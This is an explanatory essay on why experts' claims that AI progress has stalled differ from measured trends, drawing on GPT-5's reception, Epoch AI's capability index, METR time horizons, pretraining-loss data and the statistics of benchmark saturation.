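# Why experts' sense of AI progress differs from the measured trends

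## What does it mean to say that AI progress has stalled?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write prose, answer questions and produce working code. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have released new models every few months. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and capability means what an AI system can do under given conditions. A plateau claim is a claim that the capability of frontier models has stopped improving or that progress has slowed sharply. Researchers and commentators have made plateau claims repeatedly since 2022. Over the same period, most measures of AI capability have kept rising, some faster than before.

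GPT-5 is a useful case because both sides were judging the same product in the same month. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many observers called it a disappointment. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, judged it slightly better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Calcalist (2025) asked whether generative models were already nearing their limits, and TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) described a feeling that progress, though tangible, might no longer be exponential.

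The measurements showed no break in the trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found this very close to what would be expected from past trends. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert read METR's chart the same way in Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*. That summer, METR (2025) even suggested that autonomous abilities might have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

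The critics had a point, because GPT-5 was only a small improvement on the previous record holder. On the research institute Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scores 150.0, while OpenAI's own o3-pro, released two months earlier, scores 147.5. Most of the gain since GPT-4 had already reached users through models released in between under other names. The blogger Zvi's *GPT-5* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who held that frontier models improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The difference between GPT-5 and a model from late 2023 was enormous. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.8 per cent on one demanding coding test and GPT-5 scored 65 per cent. Newport compared GPT-5 with the industry's promises. In a radio interview quoted in Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR’s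 All Things Considered*, he called GPT-5 "a great piece of technology" that fell short of the transformative one "we had been promised ever since GPT-4".

### What the measurements track

Test scores are one of three kinds of figures that bear on whether AI progress has stalled. They come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. To get around this, Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts old and new models on one scale.

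METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds 50 or 80 per cent of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, which gauges how difficult a task is. The model itself is usually much quicker.

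Economic use covers who uses AI, what they pay for it, and whether output or employment changes as a result. The figures come from surveys, company accounts and national statistics, so they reflect the habits of people and organisations as well as the quality of the models.

### Five different claims

Someone who says that AI has reached a plateau may mean any of these:

- Capability has stopped rising.
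- Capability is still rising, but more slowly than before.
- One method of improving models, the use of ever larger pretraining runs, yields less than it did.
- New models are no more useful to the person speaking.
- AI has not changed the economy.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives historical examples of a stop and a slowdown. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had exhausted the easier finds, but continued. A stop is a stronger claim than a slowdown and easier to refute, because a few clearly better models are enough. The record on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, so capability had not stopped rising, at least in the abilities that benchmarks cover. A slowdown is harder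 to establish or rule out, because that requires comparing two rates.

Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their gains to bigger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. After GPT-4, Newport wrote, the companies found that further growth in these runs brought diminishing returns, and they turned to refining models they had already pretrained. One way to refine a model is reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful results.

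The history of GPT-4.5 fits this account. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the index. That was five points below o1, a "reasoning" model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) that OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. GPT-5 then scored twelve points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train. Capability thus rose rapidly even though one very large pretraining run gave a disappointing return.

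Even the narrow claim about pretraining is weaker than it looked at the time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, so when GPT-5 broke the pattern, headlines saying scaling was dead seemed correct. Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning had become a better use of money. It roughly estimates that spending $2 million on reinforcement learning could let a model with $20 million of pretraining match one built with $200 million of pretraining and the older methods. At those prices, a company will spend less on pretraining even if pretraining works as well as ever. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more computation again.

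Usefulness is what a particular person gains from a model in their own work, after subtracting the time spent checking and fixing its output. It depends on capability and also on reliability, which is how consistently a system does what its makers designed it to do. METR found that among software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always solved could save hours, while one whose work resembles the tasks it never solved gains nothing and may have gained nothing from the previous model either, no matter how far apart the two models are on an index.

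Readers' comments under Newport's essay show the same spread. A specialist in a narrow academic field gave GPT-5 a puzzle from work. Its answer was possibly better than an older model's would have been, but it was still wrong and included invented references. Another reader had used reasoning models at work for more than a year and reported a large gain in productivity. These anecdotes don't establish how common either experience was, but they show how a person can truthfully report no benefit from a model that has improved. Marcus likewise told Newport that he heard few companies call the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, though he granted that the newer models did better on benchmarks.

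AI models can also become much more useful when their capabilities improve only slightly. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, were incremental improvements but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that let them solve much harder coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scored about three points above GPT-5, and Opus 4.5 was level with it.

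The claim about the economy depends on adoption, which begins when people or organisations start to use a technology in their daily practice. Bengio and colleagues cite medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings but often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. During those years, the system can make the diagnosis but has not yet changed medicine. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A researcher might expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, by 2030, while an economist expects no major effect on employment until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting what AI will be able to do and the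 economist is predicting when it will affect jobs.

Interconnects argues that each release adds to a stock of abilities that companies have yet to turn into products. If so, AI's economic effects could keep growing for years even after its capabilities stopped improving.

### Levels, rates and scales

A level is how capable the best model is on a given date, and a rate is how much that level changes in a year. At a launch, people usually notice the step from their previous model to the new one, rather than the level or the rate. The size of that step depends on how often companies release models. The Decoder, drawing on Epoch AI's index, reports that GPT-4 held the lead for about a year. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks. Capability can therefore rise faster than before without any single release feeling like a leap.

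GPT-5 gained only 2.5 points over o3-pro, but it did so in 58 days, a pace of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the frontier's average pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. That launch alone is not enough evidence to tell whether progress was slowing, though, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for o3-pro, 146.0 to 151.3, is wide enough to include GPT-5's score.

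"Slower than before" also has no definite meaning until somebody states the scale. Epoch AI calculates that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Working back from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives about five and a half minutes for GPT-4 and nine seconds for GPT-3. The comparison then comes out differently in each unit:

| Unit | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Which gain looks larger |
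|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes added to the time horizon | about 5 | about 130 | the later one, by far |
| Multiple of the earlier horizon | 36 | 25 | the earlier one |
| Months per doubling | about 6 | about 6 | neither |

The minutes matter most to someone deciding which jobs to give a model. The doubling time is better for extrapolation because it accounts for the months between releases and has stayed fairly steady.

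Benchmark percentages pose a similar problem. Improvements from 50 to 55 per cent and from 90 to 95 per cent both count as five points, but the first removes a tenth of a model's errors and the second removes half. Epoch AI says the second gain is arguably harder and more significant.

The complaint that progress is "no longer exponential" also depends on the measure. Since late 2024, the frontier has advanced along a roughly straight line on the capability index, while the time horizon of largely the same models has kept doubling, so progress can accurately be called either linear or exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curve, so steady exponential growth in minutes appears in its charts as a straight line. An exponential curve in those charts would mean that the time horizon was growing much faster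 than exponentially.

### Who counts as an expert

The experts in this debate are AI researchers, staff of the companies that build frontier models, trained forecasters, academics in other fields, and commentators who follow the subject closely. They form their views from different evidence. Company staff, for example, work with models the public has not seen. Globaia reports that when METR assessed research at the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, it got a higher figure for the benchmark trend than the company had published, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Company staff also have an interest in the answer. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest predictions.

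Researchers outside those companies understand how developers obtain a given result and where a test is weak, but that knowledge alone does not make them good at prediction. Forecasters practise on questions whose answers are now known, and their combined predictions have a good record on well-defined, short-term questions. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill carries over to long-range questions about unprecedented events.

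Academics outside AI can often judge a model's answers in their own field better than any AI researcher could, provided the model is current. The specialist who commented on Newport's essay could use only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for sensitive work, because those were the models in the employer's subscription. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o was about 20 points behind GPT-5, which is roughly a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

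Commentators hear from many users and companies, and they remember what executives promised. Understanding AI reported the resulting split over GPT-5. Technologists who worked with such models praised it, with Lambert calling it "phenomenal", while many pundits, especially sceptics, panned it. Differences in evidence explain only part of this split. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

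## When have experts said that progress was stalling, and what followed?

### From the first warning to the slow year after GPT-4

Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, when GPT-3 was nearly two years old. By Obsolete's account, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and zero on HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs. Marcus has since said, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, the practice of improving models only by making them bigger. On that reading, it was a claim about one method, although the title is broader.

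GPT-4 came out twelve months later and scored 86 per cent on MMLU and 67 per cent on HumanEval. In *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said that GPT-4 had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as GPT-3. The two models differed in other ways too, but such gains from a hundredfold increase are hard to reconcile with a wall in 2022. Marcus told Booth in November 2024 that he had not known exactly when the wall would come, "and we did get some more progress". Because his warning gave no date, better models could not disprove it, and he could repeat it two and a half years later.

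A less famous claim fits the figures much better. Wilkins recalls in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in 2023 that scalable AI had "reached a plateau". On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 at its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus took the record almost a year later with 126.5, and by June 2024 the best score was 130.0. This gain of about three points a year was the slowest in the series. These scores are uncertain by several points, so the true gain may have been close to zero.

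Sevilla thought such a lull was normal, since GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3. Another hundredfold increase would have needed up to a million specialised chips, and Elon Musk's Memphis cluster, one of the most ambitious new ones, had 100,000. Gates was therefore roughly right about the months before and after his remark. The lull ended in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best of them scored 136.6, and o1 reached 142.7 in December.

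### November 2024: reports of diminishing returns

The next round of claims began two months after those first reasoning models came out. Booth's article collects the press reports. Reuters and Bloomberg wrote that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from scaling. The Information reported that an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that extra computing power no longer brought the same improvements in intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a leading advocate of scaling, said the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Marcus said, "Now it seems like we are stuck."

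The public evidence was mixed. Anthropic had updated its medium-sized model, Sonnet, but not its largest, Opus, and Sonnet had become the more capable of the two. Google had likewise improved Gemini Pro but not the larger Gemini Ultra. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on several benchmarks and worse on others. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether their biggest pretraining runs had failed or were just late.

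Almost everyone with access to the evidence had a stake in whether progress was stalling. Anthropic said it had found no deviation from scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just said that the company would have failed deeply if it could not produce more powerful models. Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals, so an end to scaling would have helped it.

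Some of the people Booth interviewed gave reasons why progress might slow. Marcus suggested that there might not be enough fresh data left, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face thought there were limits to what a model could learn from text and images. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, agreed that high-quality data was scarce in reasoning and mathematics. But he argued that every tenfold increase in scale calls for new techniques, and that needing them does not mean progress as a whole will slow.

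Erdil's view held up best. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a second-generation reasoning model. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar problems. The model scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with much more computation. The test's organisers called it a genuine breakthrough but added that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it wrote that it had increased tenfold both the computation used for reinforcement learning and the computation the model uses to reason before it answers.

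The record on the index stood at 136.6 when Marcus said "stuck", having risen only ten points in the previous eighteen months. It reached 153.1 a year later and 161.7 after eighteen months, a gain of about 25 points. In a later analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90 per cent acceleration of the frontier to April 2024, seven months before the reports of a slowdown. Detecting that acceleration required data from the following year, so the critics of 2024 could not have known about it.

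Experts who said progress was stalling may also have been watching a company whose progress had not yet sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the index by developer and finds that the acceleration in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled.

Several people distinguished the narrow claim from the broad one at the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a passage that Willison quoted that talk of a wall was true in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had. He argued that it was false in a larger sense, because companies could now scale the computation a model uses to answer as well as the computation used to train it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) described the same shift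 in January. Caputo also described it in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), writing that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and drawing out the implications for laws that use model size as a sign of danger.

### August 2025: GPT-5

OpenAI set high expectations for GPT‑5 before critics had tried it, promising "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). New Scientist concluded from the model's "modest gains" that progress was slowing down, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

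Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, made a more technical argument in *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*. GPT-5's main innovation seemed to be a router, a component that decides which of several models should answer a question and how much effort to spend on it. OpenAI had not claimed any new algorithm or data. Rovatsos thought this might amount to an admission that language models could not get much better in the ways that artificial general intelligence would require. As evidence, he cited a map of North America that GPT-5 had botched and its score of 42 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which a rival, Grok 4, had reportedly scored 44. However, Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, puts Grok 4 three points below GPT-5.

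Wilkins made the strongest version of the claim, that "the tech really isn't getting better". Over the following ten months, the index rose at a pace of about 15 points a year, which refuted the claim. Rovatsos's argument is harder to settle because it concerns where progress will lead as well as how fast it is, and a method can improve quickly for years without reaching a particular goal. The same is true of a survey that Wilkins cites, in which 475 AI researchers judged it very unlikely that the current approach would lead to artificial general intelligence.

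The claims had consequences before anyone could check them. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete quotes a safety advocate who found that people in Washington already took the model's failure for granted. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, on the public's growing interest in applications, but left out his next sentence, which said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper amended the article after he complained.

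### Comparing one generation with the next

New Scientist wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter named MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored 67 per cent and GPT-5 scored 93.4 per cent.

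Both tests were close to saturation. After GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on MMLU, even a perfect model could have added only 14 points, a third of the earlier gain. On HumanEval, GPT-4 gained more correct answers than GPT-5 did, but GPT-5 made the larger proportional cut in mistakes. GPT-4 reduced failures to a third of their previous number, and GPT-5 reduced the remainder to a fifth.

Epoch AI tried to avoid the problem by using different tests for each interval, to capture progress as people perceived it at the time. It looked for benchmarks that people in the field cited widely between one release and the next, and on which the earlier model did badly. The tests for GPT-4 to GPT-5 included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) and mock problems modelled on the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements in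 both intervals, and METR's time horizons are consistent with this.

Obsolete gives figures for similar tests. GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent on one set of difficult mathematics problems in 2024, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Pro scored nearly 97 per cent. GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 69, and at least 136 newer models had overtaken GPT-4.

Using each period's own benchmarks matters because a benchmark can show a large gain only while models score in the middle of its range. HumanEval could not show how far GPT-3 was from writing a working program, because every model that fails all the problems scores zero. The benchmarks people cite at any given time are usually those on which models are starting to succeed, so they also show the change.

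The same choice limits what the comparison can prove. Counting only tests on which the earlier model struggled always leaves room for a large gain, and developers will work to improve results on tests that they and users are watching. Two dramatic gains on two different sets of tests show that progress did not stop between 2023 and 2025, but they cannot show which gain was larger or whether the pace had changed. Epoch AI itself calls the exercise difficult and subjective, partly because it compares raw percentage points.

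The starting point is a smaller weakness. Epoch AI had no results for the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME or MATH Level 5, so it used later versions and treated the gains as a loose lower bound. That bound is reliable only if the later versions were at least as good as the original. The June 2023 version, used for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, scores 121.9 on Epoch AI's own index, four points below the original, though the margins of error overlap.

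Obsolete accepted that GPT-5 might be a relative slowdown after a period of exceptional progress, but argued that this did not mean progress had stagnated.

### The sceptical claims of 2026

By 2026 sceptics had largely stopped saying that the models were not improving. In the spring METR published a time horizon of about sixteen hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and many alarmed posts followed. Marcus replied that there was no need to panic yet. He accepted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was a real advance and that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors". He also cited a chart on which Mythos was close to the existing trend of the capability index. In making that argument, he assumed that the trend was upward.

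Marcus questioned what the improvement amounted to, objecting that a 50 per cent success rate does not measure reliability and that software is only one kind of work. He also doubted that the doubling could go on indefinitely, comparing those who expected it to someone who extrapolates a baby's first months of growth to a weight of a trillion pounds. Shortages of energy or chips might interrupt it, as might the difficulty of applying methods that rely on automatic checking to less formal fields. Marcus also offered a guess about Mythos's score on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much online work a system can do, so this time part of his argument can be tested.

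Marcus has long argued that neural networks need help from symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules. He attributes much of the recent progress to such tools, including code interpreters and verifiers. If he is right, the rise in capability is compatible with his 2022 argument about pure scaling. But capability has still risen, and someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do next year does not need to know which component was responsible.

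That September, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a different case in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026). They discuss a series of announcements about software vulnerabilities, break-ins by AI models and advances in mathematics. According to Gebru and Bender, specialists who examined the announcements found that the break-ins reflected poor security and that the mathematics was less novel than it had seemed. They also argue that talk of "runaway" models makes products look powerful and shifts responsibility away from the companies that built them.

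None of this is strictly a claim that progress has plateaued. A company can exaggerate a result that is still better than last year's, and a system that breaks into a poorly secured target may have been unable to do so a year before. Gebru and Bender's examples end in September 2026, so their criticism applies to those announcements, and later results need to be judged on their own evidence. New figures on the speed of progress came from inside the companies that autumn.

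### Was pretraining really stalling?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This kind of evidence had been missing two years earlier. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that sees the words "I really like" when the actual next word is "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the overall loss is the average over a long text. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training.

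Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he set side by side, with capability on Anthropic's own version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
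| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 is 22 points more capable. On Epoch AI's public index the gap is 18 points, which is more than a year's progress at the recent average rate. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from the extra computation o3 uses on each answer, but o3 learned to use that computation well through training after pretraining. GPT-4.5, the released version of Orion, had the best pretraining of the four models but scored lower than either reasoning model.

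Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* covers a wider sample of 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 index points a year, about half the rate at which the best downloadable models were improving. Better pretraining therefore still accounted for much of the progress, at least in this group.

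These figures give the sceptics of 2024 considerable support. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. The reporters who wrote that bigger pretraining runs were disappointing were describing a real problem at the company.

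What the figures refute is the step from that problem to a general stall, because capability rose while the loss hardly moved.

The idea that pretraining had run out also looks wrong. Cotra and Denain find that from February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster than before. The explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss had been flat because OpenAI was not managing to train much better base models, and the flat stretch does not show that larger ones would have brought little. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI has not published that chart.

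The loss data also have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Newer models train on more code, which could make them look better on a test made of code, although Ivanov got much the same result with ordinary web text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into units, which may distort comparisons between models from before and after the change. Comparisons between GPT-4o and o3 avoid this problem because both came after it.

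The capability indices show no jump to match the sudden improvement in loss in 2026 either, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. For four years, then, pretraining loss alone would have been a misleading measure of the speed of AI progress, suggesting first a stall and then a leap.

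### The record of claims

| Date and speaker | Claim | Which meaning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022, Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | One method yields less (his later gloss) | GPT-4 followed within a year, with about 100 times GPT-3's computation |
| 2023, Gates | Scalable AI has reached a plateau | Capability has stopped rising | Nearly right until mid-2024, wrong by the end of that year |
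| November 2024, press reports and Sutskever | Bigger models bring diminishing returns | One method yields less | Largely right about OpenAI until early 2026, when pretraining sped up |
| November 2024, Marcus | "Now it seems like we are stuck" | Capability has stopped rising | Wrong: the index record rose 16 points in a year |
| August 2025, New Scientist | GPT-5's modest gains suggest a slowdown | Capability is rising more slowly | Not borne out: about 15 points a year over the next ten months |
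| August 2025, Wilkins | The technology isn't getting better | Capability has stopped rising | Wrong within months |
| Spring 2026, Marcus | Coding gains are real but unreliable and narrow, and doubling will end | None of the five; closest to a future slowdown | Open |
| September 2026, Gebru and Bender | Companies exaggerate what their models have achieved | None of the five; a claim about publicity | Open, and compatible with rising capability |

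## What do test scores show once they are put on a common scale?

GPT-5 had little room to improve on GPT-4's scores on MMLU and HumanEval, the two tests New Scientist used as examples. Every test with a maximum score eventually has this problem, and it distorts measured progress long before any model gets close to 100 per cent. The remedy, which comes from psychometrics, the science of testing people, is to estimate the test-taker's ability and the test's difficulty separately.

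### Why a single test traces an S-curve

Suppose that a model's capability and a test's difficulty are both numbers on one scale. A simple formula then gives the model's chance of success on a question:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty)))

When a model's capability equals the difficulty, the exponential term is 1 and the chance of success is one half. That chance rises from near zero for models far below the difficulty to near one for models far above it, so a plot of score against capability forms a stretched S.

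Now let capability rise by exactly one unit every half-year, from three units below the test's difficulty to three units above it:

| Months | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in the last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 6 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 12 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 18 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 24 | +1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 30 | +2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 36 | +3 | 95% | 7 points |

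Progress is constant throughout, but the gains in test scores triple in the first eighteen months and later fall from 23 points back to 7. Anyone who looked only at the third year's scores would conclude that progress was slowing.

Scores near the bottom of the curve are misleading in the same way. On a hard new test, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes the same increase in capability as a rise from 10 to 18.5 per cent, or from 50 to 67, even though it looks negligible.

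Converting scores to log-odds removes the distortion. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and under the formula above they equal capability minus difficulty. Scores of 50, 73 and 88 per cent become 0, 1 and 2, so steady progress appears as a straight line. On this scale, the step from 90 to 95 per cent is nearly four times as large as the step from 50 to 55. GPT-4 scored 67 per cent on HumanEval and GPT-5 scored 93.4 per cent, an improvement almost as large as one from 27 to 73 per cent.

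The conversion doesn't work for a score of zero, such as GPT-3's on HumanEval, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) mentions two further complications. Random guessing earns 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the questions or answers can keep even a perfect model below 100 per cent.

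Tests also differ in how steep their curves are. If all the questions are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a small range of capability. In the example above, the climb from 12 to 88 per cent takes two years, but on a test twice as steep it would take one. Epoch AI notes that a steep curve suggests a test will saturate quickly, while a test with a shallower curve can distinguish models over a wider range. For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn against inferring that progress has accelerated when several tests saturate in quick succession. The tests may have been steep or similar in difficulty.

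### How long a test stays useful

Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark stays useful for one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines this lifespan, using 60 text-only benchmarks drawn mainly from major developers' technical reports.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and the best score is near the highest that the test seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error, the size of difference that chance alone might produce. They convert this ratio into an index between 0 and 1 with the formula exp(−ratio²), and count 0.7 or more as high saturation.

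Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth-best scores 86 per cent. On a test of 400 questions, the index is 0.86, which is high. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same scores give an index of 0.47, which is moderate, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer rank the leading models. Some of these tests may be far from solved. The index does not consider how high the scores are, so five models bunched at 30 per cent would also count as saturated. When nearly equal scores at the top of a league table are cited as evidence of a plateau, they may mean only that the test is too small to show which model is ahead.

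Age and size were the most consistent predictors of whether a benchmark was saturated. The effect of age is modest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly a result of how the index is calculated, as the example with 400 and 10,000 questions shows.

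Tests written by experts took longer to saturate than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Tests with open-ended answers did not clearly take longer than multiple-choice ones. ARC-AGI, the puzzle set on which o3's results drew attention, was among the tests not yet saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 whose questions were kept secret, though with only eight private benchmarks they could have missed a moderate effect. Secrecy guards against contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, but models can still saturate a secret test by getting better at the task.

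### Joining many tests into one scale

If each test is useful for only a few years, tracking progress for longer requires combining tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links tests using models that have scores on more than one of them.

In a simple example, an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which can be set at 0. A newer model scores 88 per cent on the easy test and 27 per cent on a hard one. By the formula, its capability is 2 and the hard test's difficulty is 3. The newest model has taken only the hard test and scored 73 per cent, so its capability is 4. The newest model can be placed four units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common, because the second model took both tests.

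Ho and colleagues did the same with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 scores, and they had 1,324, about a fifth of them. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since it would be too weakly tied to the rest. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty of 0, and give every benchmark the same slope, meaning the steepness of its curve.
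2. Use the formula, with the slope added, to predict each score in the table.
3. Adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. A small penalty discourages extreme values.
4. Fix the scale. The formula depends only on differences, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1.

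A high score on a hard benchmark raises a model's estimated capability more than a high score on an easy one, and nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight line that appears when Epoch AI plots capability against time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

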